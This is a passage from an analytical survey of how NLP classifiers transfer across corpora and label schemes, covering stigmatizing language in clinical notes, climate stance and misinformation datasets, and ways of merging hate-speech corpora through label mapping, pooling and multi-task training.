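| Prompt-based, term named | 30 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

When the drop is measured from the target score, the two transfer directions are about equal for one method, and training on MIMIC-IV transfers worse for the other two. Also, the 30-point drop in the published comparison comes from the last row, and the 9-point drop comes from the middle one.

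However, the target scores for MIMIC-IV are very uncertain. If the team divided its 275 passages in the same proportions as the obstetric ones, about 165 were for training and 55 for testing. The best in-corpus score on MIMIC-IV, 0.803, has a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.91. A larger training set would probably have raised that score, which would make the drop from obstetrics to MIMIC-IV larger. We can't tell from these figures which direction of transfer is worse, but there is no longer evidence that training on MIMIC-IV transfers better.

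Other models in the appendix show the same pattern. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV with the search term named, the 8-billion-parameter Med42 scored 0.56 on held-out MIMIC-IV passages and 0.82 on the obstetric passages, which come from another hospital. The second score is presumably higher because the obstetric passages are easier.

The appendix also contains at least one error. It lists a macro-F1 of 0.73 for Llama 3.2 on the obstetric notes, but the average precision of 0.82 and average recall of 0.53 allow at most 0.65. In the Med42-8B row, the scores for the two hospitals seem to be swapped, because the smaller test set has the narrower margin of error.

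### Specialty or hospital

Landi and colleagues conclude from the asymmetry that variety of specialties matters more than differences between institutions. Their design can't separate the two, because both directions involve the same change of hospital and specialty, along with a change from delivery notes to discharge summaries. They acknowledge that they would need more specialties from one healthcare system to identify the source of the shift.

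Harrigian and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two datasets that each covered several specialties. They labelled 5,201 passages from five specialties at Johns Hopkins, including obstetrics, and 5,043 from MIMIC-IV. One task was to detect doubt about patients or descriptions of them as obstinate. The other two concerned whether patients followed medical advice and how their behaviour was described. The table gives the drops in macro-F1 points.

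| Task | Hopkins to MIMIC-IV, from source score | MIMIC-IV to Hopkins, from source score | Hopkins to MIMIC-IV, from target score | MIMIC-IV to Hopkins, from target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility and obstinacy | 19 | −3 | 8 | 8 |
| Compliance | −1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Descriptors | 12 | −3 | 5 | 4 |

For credibility and descriptors, training on Hopkins seems to transfer much worse than training on MIMIC-IV, just as training on obstetrics did. For compliance, training on MIMIC-IV seems to transfer worse, because compliance is the only task where MIMIC-IV is easier. Measured from the target score, every drop is between 3 and 8 points, and the drops in the two directions are nearly equal. A difference in difficulty between the corpora is enough to produce the asymmetry, even when neither corpus is limited to one specialty.

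The smaller drops still give some support to the idea that specialty matters. Classifiers lost 3 to 8 points when moved between Hopkins and MIMIC-IV, which overlap in specialty, compared with 21 and 23 points for GatorTron with prompt-based fine-tuning. But Harrigian and colleagues also used different labels and several times as many training passages, which could also help explain the gap between the studies.

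The errors are better evidence. Thirteen of the 55 terms never appeared in the obstetric sample, and they account for 65 of the 275 MIMIC-IV passages. GatorTron classified the passages for seven of these terms correctly, and its mistakes on the other six often involved psychiatric notes. It also missed labels that a familiar word had never had in training. In the obstetric sample, "angry" was always stigmatizing and "believes" was always neutral, but each sometimes had the opposite label in MIMIC-IV.

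Harrigian and colleagues independently found that models trained on Hopkins notes struggled with MIMIC-IV's psychiatric notes, in which patients often describe their own behaviour. The models also made mistakes on mentions of relatives, which are more common when a patient in intensive care can't speak. Both problems come from the kind of care, so they would probably arise within a single hospital too. Neither paper reports how many errors these problems caused, so their share of the drop is unknown.

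Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find stigmatizing language about substance use in intensive care notes from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital. They also tested it on intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin, labelled by the same procedure. The model did no worse at the new hospital, with a macro-F1 of 0.970 on held-out MIMIC-III notes, 46% of them stigmatizing, and 0.978 on a sample of Wisconsin notes, half of them stigmatizing.

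The score fell to 0.759 on all 288,130 Wisconsin notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatizing. Label shift explains this drop. A false positive rate of about 1.3% is consistent with both Wisconsin scores, but when only 0.72% of notes are stigmatizing, it means that nearly two-thirds of the flagged notes are false positives.

This was an easy test of transfer, though. The procedure labelled 90% of the MIMIC-III notes containing a listed term as stigmatizing, and most of the other notes contained no such term. A model can do well by recognising phrases such as "alcohol abuse", which have the same meaning in Wisconsin and Boston. The result does not show that a classifier trained at one hospital could correctly classify uses of words like "difficult" at another.

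Harrigian and colleagues could separate the two causes with labels they already have. They could train a classifier on four of the five Hopkins specialties and test it on the fifth, keeping the hospital and labelling scheme the same. They could then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop between hospitals. Privacy rules prevent them from sharing the Hopkins notes, so no other team could run this test.

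### Word lists that rarely agree

Most of these corpora are built by searching for listed terms, so a classifier never learns from passages without those terms. Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024) started *CARE-SD* with 18 stigmatizing labels, such as "junkie" and "noncompliant", and six expressions of doubt. They used word vectors and GPT-3.5 to suggest related terms, removed the unsuitable ones by hand, and had two annotators label 1,000 matching MIMIC-III sentences for each category. The best classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.79 for stigmatizing labels and 0.84 for doubt.

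Walker and colleagues dropped "difficult" from their list because it usually described an illness or a clinical situation. This removed many irrelevant matches, but it also removed sentences calling a patient a "difficult historian", unless they contained another listed term. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, a study of New York City's public hospitals, searched for "difficult patient" instead. Landi and colleagues searched for "difficult" alone and let their annotators decide which uses counted. Classifiers trained on these corpora would therefore have learned from different sets of sentences containing "difficult".

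The CARE-SD scores come from tests on notes from the same corpus the classifiers were trained on, MIMIC-III. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) later applied the classifiers to a much larger set of notes, also from MIMIC-III. It found 25% more expressions of doubt per note about men than about women, whereas earlier studies had found more about women. The researchers suggest that conditions related to alcohol or drugs, which may be more common among men in intensive care, could explain the difference. Without a test at another hospital, it is hard to tell whether the result differs because of the patients or the classifiers.

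Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, compared four published lists, including those from CARE-SD and from Harrigian and colleagues. Of 321 distinct terms, 276 appeared on only one list. Only three terms, "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent", appeared on all four.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. It counts "nonadherent" and "nonadherence" as separate terms, one list began as advice on how to talk about diabetes, and CARE-SD's list includes its expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues also calculated an average similarity in meaning of 1.52, where scores above 2.5 indicate a close relationship. That figure is hard to interpret because it averages over every pair of words from two lists. Even a list compared with itself would score lower because of unrelated pairs such as "junkie" and "reluctant".

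A longer list of terms does not solve the problem. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched AI-drafted notes for 251 terms and found at least one in 21.4% of 66,297 note sections. "Control" and "believes" made up more than half of the matches, and even "failure" and "non-alcoholic" counted. The share rose to 24.0% after clinicians edited the drafts, and the researchers conclude that editing can add stigmatizing language. But the word clinicians added most often was "states", which may only introduce what a patient said.

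Differences in search terms and labelling rules can greatly change how stigmatizing the same hospital's notes appear. According to *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, 64.4% of Harrigian and colleagues' MIMIC-IV passages are stigmatizing when their labels are merged into two classes. The figure for Landi and colleagues' passages, also from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, is 26.9%. Harrigian and colleagues count "mother declines vaccines" as negative, for example, while under Landi and colleagues' instructions a term is neutral if it refers to a relative.

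The share of notes labelled stigmatizing depends on the definition, even when the notes stay the same. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, it rose from 33% to 43% of 754 notes when misgendering was counted.

"Stigma" can also refer to what patients themselves experience. In *Detecting HIV-Related Stigma in Clinical Narratives Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for these experiences, such as patients keeping a diagnosis secret from their family. A note can record such an experience in sympathetic, neutral language.

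### Labels from clinicians, not patients

Landi and colleagues had three clinicians label the passages. Harrigian and colleagues used a clinician and two research assistants, and the CARE-SD annotators were a physician assistant and a behavioural data scientist. None of these teams asked patients to label the notes, although US law now gives patients access to them.

Landi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels capture only the clinician's perspective, and Harrigian and colleagues warn that patients and medical staff may judge the same language differently. A doctor may read "poor historian" as a routine warning that the patient's account is incomplete, while the patient may read it as an accusation.

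Patients might label the passages differently from the original annotators, which would be concept shift. A classifier could then transfer perfectly between hospitals and still miss language that offends the patients it describes. Researchers could measure this shift by having patients relabel the 1,290 passages from Mount Sinai and Boston under the existing instructions.

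## Climate text: stance, sentiment and misinformation labels

Researchers label climate text in three ways that are easy to confuse. Sentiment labels record the feeling a text conveys, stance labels record the writer's position on some question, and misinformation labels record whether the text makes a false or misleading claim. Much of this text is about floods, fires and heat waves, so it uses negative words whatever the writer thinks of climate policy.

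### One tweet under three schemes

*Analyzing the Dynamics of Climate Change Discourse on Twitter* (Shiwakoti, Thapa and colleagues, 2024) introduces ClimaConvo, a corpus of 15,309 tweets from 2022 with climate hashtags. One tweet calls a heat wave in India and Pakistan "so frightening" and says the coming months look challenging.

A sentiment annotator would call this tweet negative, but Shiwakoti and colleagues give it as an example of a neutral stance, since it neither supports nor opposes climate action. The stance label also depends on the question. If annotators were asked whether the tweet treats climate change as a serious concern, many would probably say yes, especially as it ends with #climatecrisis. Under a misinformation scheme, it would count as harmless because it makes no false claim about the climate.

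Text that opposes climate action can also have positive sentiment. The invented tweet "Another lovely mild winter, and the crops are thriving. Some crisis!" is cheerful, but it dismisses concern about climate change and suggests that the effects are not bad, a standard category of climate misinformation. A developer who used negative sentiment to find opponents of climate action would flag the first tweet and miss this one.

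In *Exploring climate change on Twitter using seven aspects*, Effrosynidis, Sylaios and Arampatzis (2022) report a 90% correlation between sentiment and stance in 15 million climate tweets, with denial linked to negative sentiment. This doesn't show that one label can replace the other, because the correlation is between averages over many tweets, and individual tweets can still differ widely. Models assigned both labels, and if they relied on the same words, their shared errors would raise the correlation.

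### Stance corpora with different questions

Three well-known climate corpora have label sets that look almost interchangeable.

| Corpus | Texts | What the label is about | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSMOG | 2,050 opinions from US news articles | whether global warming is a serious concern | agree, neutral, disagree |
| ClimateStance | 3,777 tweets from the 2019 UN climate conference | preventing climate change | in favour, against, ambiguous |
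| Climate sentiment tweets | tweets from 2015 to 2018 | climate change in general | pro, anti, neutral, news |

*DeSMOG* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) introduced the first corpus, also known as the Global Warming Stance Dataset. *Towards Answering Climate Questionnaires from Unstructured Climate Reports* (Spokoyny, Laud and colleagues, 2023) describes the second and includes it in a benchmark. The third is called a sentiment dataset, but *Analyzing Public opinion on Climate Change via Twitter* lists its labels as Anti, Neutral, Pro and News, which describe a position or a type of text rather than a feeling.

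"News" has no counterpart in the other two corpora. A headline reporting that seas are rising faster than expected would be labelled "news" in the third corpus, but probably "agree" in DeSMOG and "ambiguous" in ClimateStance. "Ambiguous" also does not quite match "neutral", since a text with an unclear position is different from a text with no position.

Even labels that seem to match can conflict. The sentence "Climate change terrifies me, but this carbon tax will ruin us and must go" belongs under "agree" in DeSMOG because it presents global warming as a serious concern. In ClimateStance it would probably be "against", because it opposes a measure to prevent climate change. No label mapping can fix this, because DeSMOG's "agree" class includes both text that supports climate policy and text that opposes it.

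Some DeSMOG opinions are hard to label even with a single question. The annotators used all three labels for a statement that global warming would open parts of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling, which could be meant as a warning or as a benefit depending on who said it. Agreement was moderate (alpha of 0.54 to 0.64). The annotators' politics had little effect on the labels, as Republicans were only about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree".

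Luo and colleagues first tried to avoid manual labelling by training classifiers on text labelled by its source: tweets from climate activists and sceptics, and headlines from very partisan outlets. These classifiers did poorly on news articles. The researchers mention this result in a footnote but give no scores. The training and test data also differed in both the texts and the labelling method, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of either difference.

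Language models that have not been trained on these corpora also score poorly on the stance labels. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on ClimateStance. It scored 0.26 without examples and 0.64 with five labelled examples in the prompt. On the main categories of the misinformation corpus CARDS, the examples raised its score only from 0.56 to 0.59. The ClimateStance examples may have shown the model what the labels meant, or just how to format its answer.

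### From contrarian blogs to tweets

CARDS, which Travis Coan and colleagues published in 2021, sorts climate misinformation by the claim it makes. Its five main categories are claims that global warming isn't happening, that humans aren't causing it, that its impacts aren't bad, that solutions won't work, and that climate science or the climate movement is unreliable. Each category has subcategories, and paragraphs with no such claim get a separate label. That label covers writing by both activists and neutral reporters, so nobody can recover a stance label from it.

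The original classifier was trained on paragraphs from contrarian blogs and conservative think tanks. In *Augmented CARDS*, Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) tested it on tweets that climate experts had labelled under the same taxonomy. They then built a two-stage version that first decides whether a text makes a contrarian claim, and then which one. They added tweets to the first stage's training data. The table gives F1 scores.

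| Task | Test texts | Original CARDS | Augmented CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian or not | blogs and think tanks | 0.903 | 0.891 |
| Contrarian or not | tweets from the added corpus | 0.681 | 0.882 |
| Contrarian or not | expert-labelled tweets | 0.678 | 0.811 |
| Which claim | blogs and think tanks | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Which claim | expert-labelled tweets | 0.437 | 0.536 |

On the expert-labelled tweets, the original classifier scored 22 points below its source score on the first task and 29 below on the second. The new version recovered 13 of those points on the first task and 10 on the second. Rojas and colleagues did not train a classifier on expert-labelled tweets, so some of the remaining gap may be because short tweets are harder for any classifier.

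Class balance also affects the scores. About 60% of the expert-labelled tweets contain a contrarian claim. If the F1 for the first task counts only the contrarian class, a program that flagged every tweet would score about 0.75, more than the original classifier. On an average day, Augmented CARDS flagged 15.5% of ordinary climate tweets, so its precision on them is probably lower than in the test.

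Rojas and colleagues describe the added tweets as a University of Waterloo corpus, 90% verified and 10% misleading. A catalogue record for the climate sentiment tweets, Bauch's *Twitter Climate Change Sentiment Dataset* (2025), links them to that paper, so the two corpora are probably the same. If they are, the first stage was trained to detect misinformation partly on stance labels, with "anti" treated as "misleading". This might help explain why the new version gained 20 points on that corpus but only 13 on the tweets that experts had labelled for their claims.

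Part of the gain on the second task comes from a change in the label set. CARDS had merged conspiracy theories with attacks on the reliability of climate scientists and activists, but Rojas and colleagues separated them because conspiracy theories are common on Twitter. The original classifier can't assign the new label, so its average includes a zero for that category. Over the other 18 categories, the average rises from 0.461 to 0.531, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. The zero doesn't explain the original drop, because the classifier's score on blogs seems to include it too.

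The next table shows F1 for the five contrarian claims that Rojas and colleagues name as most prominent on Twitter.

| Claim | Expert-labelled tweets | Original CARDS | Augmented CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists or activists are unreliable | 498 | 0.386 | 0.535 |
| Climate change is a conspiracy | 200 | none | 0.629 |
| Global warming has natural causes | 154 | 0.681 | 0.694 |
| Climate policies are harmful | 103 | 0.385 | 0.494 |
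| Extreme weather isn't linked to climate change | 89 | 0.464 | 0.520 |

The original classifier did best on natural causes, perhaps because blog posts and tweets use much the same vocabulary for that argument. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) found that keyword methods often do surprisingly well on corporate climate text, so topic words may be a useful cue or a shortcut here as well. Personal attacks vary more in wording, but their low score also reflects the old labels. A classifier that followed the original scheme perfectly would label all 200 conspiracy tweets as attacks, which would limit its F1 for attacks to 0.83.

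Rojas and colleagues applied the new version to five million tweets and concluded that over half of the contrarian claims were attacks on climate actors or conspiracy theories. This proportion is a rough estimate because the F1 scores for those two categories were 0.535 and 0.629.

### From curated claims to TikTok comments

Gao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse*, applied a classifier trained on edited claims to TikTok comments. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on QuotaClimat, a corpus of 6,091 climate statements with seven misinformation labels and one for irrelevant text. The labels resemble those of CARDS, but separate attacks on climate science from attacks on scientists and activists, and include a category for claims that we need fossil fuels. The classifier's accuracy on held-out QuotaClimat statements was 0.75.

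The researchers then checked its labels on TikTok comments in three ways.

| Comments | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 that closely resemble a QuotaClimat claim | the label of that claim | 79% | 0.72 |
| 200 that resemble no claim so closely | ChatGPT's label | 89% | 0.54 |
| 100 chosen at random | two human annotators | not given | 0.57 and 0.55 |

The 79% comes from an easy sample, so it is not directly comparable with the lower accuracy on QuotaClimat. A program selected comments that were close in meaning to an existing claim, and the classifier may have trained on some of those claims. The program also made mistakes, such as matching a comment that the climate is changing too fast with a joke that the climate changes every year with the seasons. The comment expresses concern and the claim mocks that concern, but the test counts the claim's label as correct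 for both.

ChatGPT supplied the comparison labels for the second sample, so the 89% measures agreement between two models. With a kappa of 0.54, that figure implies that the models would agree on about 76% of comments by chance, which would happen if both labelled nearly nine in ten comments irrelevant. They could therefore agree on most comments while often disagreeing about which ones contain misinformation.

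The human check is the most informative of the three. The two annotators agreed with each other fairly well (kappa of 0.76), so people can apply the categories to TikTok comments, but the classifier agreed with each annotator much less. The size of this gap is uncertain because the check used only 100 comments, and without a kappa for QuotaClimat, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the move to TikTok.

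Gao and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the labels this classifier had assigned. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on held-out comments, but the earlier classifier had labelled those comments too. The score therefore measures how well the new classifier reproduces the old one's judgements, including its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are noisy and use them mainly to study patterns across many comments.

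### Toxicity in climate discussions

Researchers use general toxicity or bias classifiers on climate discussions, but no published study seems to have measured how accurate they are there. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) scored climate tweets with Perspective API and separately used Augmented CARDS to find claims that obstruct climate action. Its examples of uncivil tweets include insults against both climate science and people who deny it.

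Hostility is common on both sides, so stance results can't fill the gap. Effrosynidis and colleagues' model found aggressive language in 42% of deniers' tweets and 27% of believers' tweets. But believers wrote over nine times as many tweets, so deniers account for about 11% of the aggressive ones. A classifier that used aggression to detect denial would be wrong about most of the tweets it flagged.

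ClimaConvo has labels for both stance and hate speech, so it could be used to test classifiers trained under another scheme. Shiwakoti and colleagues trained and tested their own hate speech classifiers on it, with a best macro-F1 of 0.708, but did not try one trained elsewhere. Their definition of hate speech is also unusually broad. One of their examples of hate speech against organisations is a call to drive two organisations out of Bangladesh over a coal plant. Of the 999 hateful tweets aimed at a specific target, only 44 are aimed at a community. Other corpora usually define hate speech as hate against social groups, and a perfect detector of that would miss at least 95% of the 999 tweets.

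A broader toxicity classifier such as Perspective would suit these labels better. Researchers could measure its false positive rate on the harmless tweets about floods and heat waves to see whether it misclassifies the language of disasters as hostile, but they would have to do this before the service closes.

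## Merging corpora and converting between label schemes

Many corpora exist for hate speech and news bias, and together they cover more topics, platforms and kinds of abuse than any one of them does. To use several at once, a developer has to decide how to handle labels that don't match.

### Reducing every scheme to two labels

The crudest solution is to map every corpus's labels onto the same small set. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) reduced the labels of sixteen corpora in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese to "hate" and "neutral". Twelve already had two labels. Davidson's corpus, HateXplain and the Vietnamese corpus ViHSD separate hate speech from offensive language, so the researchers merged both into "hate". In AbusEval, they merged implicit and explicit abuse.

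After the merger, 83% of Davidson's tweets count as hate, although the original annotators had labelled about 93% of these offensive but not hateful. Davidson's corpus is also the largest of the seven English ones, and by the published counts these relabelled tweets make up nearly half of all the English training examples of "hate". A classifier trained on these labels learns largely to detect offensive language.

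Dang and colleagues warn that merging categories may inflate recall on corpora whose positive class was already broader. Any broad label also lowers precision, which is a bigger problem than inflated recall for anyone looking for hate speech in the narrow sense.

The merged label also means different things in different corpora. An insult that targets no group counts as hate in Davidson's corpus but not in HatEval. BERT trained on seven of the sixteen corpora had a macro-F1 of 0.49 on Davidson's test tweets, where flagging every tweet would give 0.45. After training on all sixteen, it scored 0.91. The first score is so low that Davidson's corpus was probably not among the seven, in which case the classifier learned the broad meaning of "hate" only after training on Davidson's labels. Unfamiliar vocabulary may also have lowered the first score.

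Shubeli and colleagues used a mapping that stays closer to the original meaning of hate. From Davidson's corpus, they dropped tweets labelled offensive unless at least one annotator had called them hate. The offensive tweets they kept make up 69.8% of the hate examples, so the hate label roughly means that at least one annotator considered the tweet hateful. Only 8,904 of about 24,800 tweets remain, and the test no longer measures how often a classifier mistakes ordinary vulgarity for hate.

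The mapping rule also differs between corpora. It labels a tweet from Davidson's corpus as hate if the tweet has one vote for hate and two for offensive, but it removes a HateXplain post with the same votes. A HateXplain post with one vote each for hate, offensive and normal becomes "not hate". There are 919 such posts, about a tenth of the "not hate" examples from that corpus. A mapping can therefore introduce concept shift of its own, even when it is meant to preserve the original meaning.

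Mappings outside hate speech lose information too. For the media bias benchmark MBIB, Wessel and colleagues reduced a six-level scale of truthfulness to two labels, and "barely true" became "true". They also split toxicity scores at 0.5, so a comment that 45% of raters found toxic gets the same label as one that no rater did. But they kept the original labels next to the new ones, so other researchers can choose a different mapping.

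### Pooling the texts

Once the labels match in form, a developer can merge the corpora and train one classifier on all of them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados did this with 58,213 training tweets and, for each language model, compared the result with a classifier trained on the best single corpus. Because the merged corpus was 11 to 51 times larger than the best single corpus, they also drew a sample from it that was the same size as the single corpus and had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets.

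The table gives the average macro-F1 over twelve test sets. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, leave out DEAP, the corpus about prejudice against East Asians.

| Model | Best single corpus | Pool of equal size | Full pool | Best single corpus, without DEAP | Pool of equal size, without DEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.583 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.624 | 0.700 |
| TimeLMs | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.707 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
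| RoBERTa | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| BERT | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.679 | 0.606 | 0.625 |

Pooling still gains 3 to 10 points when the amount of training data stays the same, but much of this gain comes from DEAP. On DEAP, the single-corpus classifiers scored between 0.10 and 0.20. The equal-size pools scored between 0.49 and 0.54, which is at best slightly better than flagging every tweet. Without DEAP, the equal-size pool gains 8 points for BERTweet, 2 for BERT and nothing for the other two models. The full pool still gains 5 to 9 points, so more data helps more reliably than more varied data.

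Even these gains are weak evidence of how well pooling works on a new corpus, because all twelve test corpora also supplied training tweets to the pool, whereas each single-corpus classifier trained on only one of them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados therefore collected a separate test set of 171 tweets, mostly posted around International Women's Day and the international day against homophobia. The equal-size pool did best with every model, scoring 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.51 to 0.64 for the full pool and 0.51 to 0.59 for the best single corpus. They attribute this to its balanced classes. But one person labelled the tweets, and only 20 are hateful, so each additional hateful tweet detected raises recall by 5 points.

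Pooling corpora leaves conflicts between their labels unresolved. Suppose one corpus labels 3,000 merely offensive tweets as hate, and another labels 1,000 similar tweets as harmless. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises its cross-entropy by giving all of them a 0.75 probability of being hate. It will then flag such tweets because the first corpus contributed more of them, although nobody decided that the pooled data should count merely offensive tweets as hate.

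If the corpora look different, the classifier can learn a shortcut, recognising which corpus a text resembles and applying that corpus's rule. In Dang and colleagues' pool, 83% of Davidson's tweets are hate but only 12% of those in a corpus about the US election, so resembling a Davidson tweet is strong evidence of hate. This shortcut raises a score calculated over the merged test texts. For BERT trained on all sixteen corpora, they report an English average of 0.87, but the mean of its seven separate English scores is 0.78. Researchers who pool corpora should report a score for each one.

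### One encoder with several output layers

Multi-task training lets each corpus keep its own labels. The model has one shared encoder, the part of a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each corpus. For "you suck", the Davidson layer can predict "offensive" and the HatEval layer "not hate", and both can be correct under their own label schemes.

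Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, trained BERT this way on up to nine corpora. The total loss is

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ,

where Lᵢ is the cross-entropy of the output layer for corpus i on that corpus's own labels. Each output layer learns from a single corpus, while the encoder learns from all of them.

A new corpus has no output layer, so Yuan and Rizoiu tried two ways to classify its text. The first maps the labels of all the available corpora to harmful or harmless, then trains a new two-class layer on them with the encoder frozen. The second maps each existing layer's prediction to the same two classes and takes a majority vote. Larger corpora have more influence on the new layer, whereas the vote weights all corpora equally. Both methods bring back the label mapping that separate layers were meant to avoid, although the encoder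 has still learned from the original labels.

They tested both by leaving out one corpus at a time. The table gives macro-F1 on the omitted corpus. The first column shows the best of eight classifiers, each trained on a single other corpus. They chose the best one after seeing the results.

| Omitted corpus | Best single-corpus classifier | Multi-task, new layer | Multi-task, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
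| Davidson | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Waseem | 0.605 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Reddit | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| Gab | 0.808 | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| Fox News comments | 0.574 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Stormfront (a neo-Nazi forum) | 0.565 | 0.683 | 0.677 |
| HASOC 2019 (tweets) | 0.596 | 0.531 | 0.483 |
| HatEval | 0.586 | 0.645 | 0.632 |
| PubFigs-L (tweets by US public figures) | 0.566 | 0.618 | 0.623 |

Multi-task training did best on seven of the nine corpora, even against a baseline chosen in hindsight. On Waseem, its vote scored no better than a classifier that flags nothing. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute this to the corpus's unusually specific labels. A general idea of harm does little to help find tweets that are sexist only under the Waseem guideline.

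Yuan and Rizoiu compared their model with single-corpus classifiers and with published results, but not with a single classifier trained on the merged labels, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of separate output layers. The improvement may come from using eight corpora instead of one.

Labels from the target corpus still make a large difference. The multi-task model scored 0.645 on HatEval without HatEval's training data and 0.753 with it. When the researchers added other corpora to the target corpus's own training data, most of the improvement came from the first five.

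### Fifty-nine tasks for news bias

In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to news on a larger scale. They assembled 59 tasks with 1,210,084 labelled sentences, covering media bias, hate speech, sentiment, stance, fake news and other subjects. They trained a RoBERTa encoder on all the tasks, then fine-tuned it on BABE.

With so many tasks, some can dominate training. A task with more classes starts with a larger loss, because guessing evenly among n classes gives a cross-entropy of log n. MAGPIE divides each task's loss by log n, so guessing gives about the same loss in every task. Each training step also uses the same number of sentences from every task, regardless of the task's size.

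Two tasks can also require conflicting changes to the encoder's parameters. The gradients of their losses, g and h, determine these changes and conflict when g·h is negative. In that case, a method called PCGrad replaces g with g − (g·h / h·h)h, which removes the part of g that opposes h. Horych and colleagues used a version of PCGrad that needs less memory.

The model reached an F1 of 0.841 on BABE, averaged over 30 random seeds, compared with 0.808 for RoBERTa trained on BABE alone. Training first on ten random tasks gave 0.819, and training first on ten tasks chosen for their similarity to BABE gave 0.823. Training on the full set of 59 tasks also reduced the fine-tuning steps needed for BABE to 15% of the usual number, not counting the initial training.

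The tasks had separate output layers but still interfered with one another because they shared an encoder. The researchers sorted the tasks into nine families and trained each pair of families together. On average, only the sentiment and emotion families improved the others, and by less than half a percent. The media bias family made the others about 2% worse, so it is unclear why training on all 59 tasks together worked best. The amount of text may matter more than how closely the tasks relate to bias.

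MAGPIE's score on BABE is also an in-corpus score, because the last training step used BABE's own labels. On MBIB, which has more varied data, its improvement over the earlier models was marginal. Multi-task training helps a developer who has some target labels, but this experiment did not test it on a corpus with no labels to train on.

### Hate speech as a quantity

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) treats hate as a quantity, whereas all the methods above treat it as a category. Its scale runs from supportive speech and counterspeech through neutral remarks to bias, hostility, dehumanization, threats of violence and calls for genocide. A user can choose the point on the scale where hate speech begins without collecting new labels.

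Annotators did not place comments on this scale directly. They answered ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting or respectful it was, by choosing among ordered levels. A statistical model then combined the answers:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator picks level k on a question, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level below. The comment's hatefulness is θ, δ is how hateful a comment has to be to score highly on that question, α is the annotator's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k. An annotator with a high α is less likely to give high ratings.

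Suppose a comment has θ = 1, the question has δ = 0.5, and τₖ is 0. For an annotator with α = −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of picking the higher of the two levels. For an annotator with α = 1, it is −0.5, and the chance is 38%. A majority vote could label the comment either way, depending on which annotators saw it. The model instead predicts that these two annotators will tend to disagree and attributes the difference to α, leaving θ unchanged.

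Estimating α requires annotators to rate overlapping sets of comments. The researchers had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person rated 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. The resulting scores were precise enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in the original theory.

Kennedy and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to predict the ten answers and converted its predictions into scores, which correlated at 0.843 with the annotators' scores. Predicting the score directly did almost as well, at 0.839. Jigsaw's toxicity classifier reached 0.655, but unlike the other two, it was trained on different data and for a different concept, so the comparison does not show that the scale transfers better.

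The scale has three limits as a way of converting labels. It measures only how a comment treats protected groups, so it can't separate "you suck" from a neutral remark. It also describes each annotator with one number. Sap and colleagues found that an annotator's attitudes can lower the ratings of some posts and raise those of others, which one number can't capture. Finally, existing corpora lack answers to the ten questions, so somebody has to relabel their texts. At the $7 that Kennedy and colleagues paid for 26 comments, four ratings for each of 1,000 comments would cost about $1,100.

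### From emotion categories to valence

Emotion corpora have a similar problem because their label formats differ. Some use categories such as joy, anger and sadness, and others rate valence as a number. In *Emotion Embeddings*, Buechel and Hahn (2023) describe data with values from 1 to 9, −3 to 3, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100, as well as yes-or-no labels.

Changing the range of a scale takes only arithmetic, but converting categories into valence requires knowing how positive each one is. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), which brings image corpora together in a space of valence and arousal (the intensity of a feeling), gives contentment a valence of 0.75 and sadness −0.896. Suppose annotators judge a text to be 70% sadness and 30% contentment. A simple estimate of its valence is the weighted average:

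0.7 × (−0.896) + 0.3 × 0.75 = −0.40

If a scale runs from −1 to 1, multiplying its scores by 4 and adding 5 converts them to a scale from 1 to 9, so a text that scored −0.4 would score 3.4.

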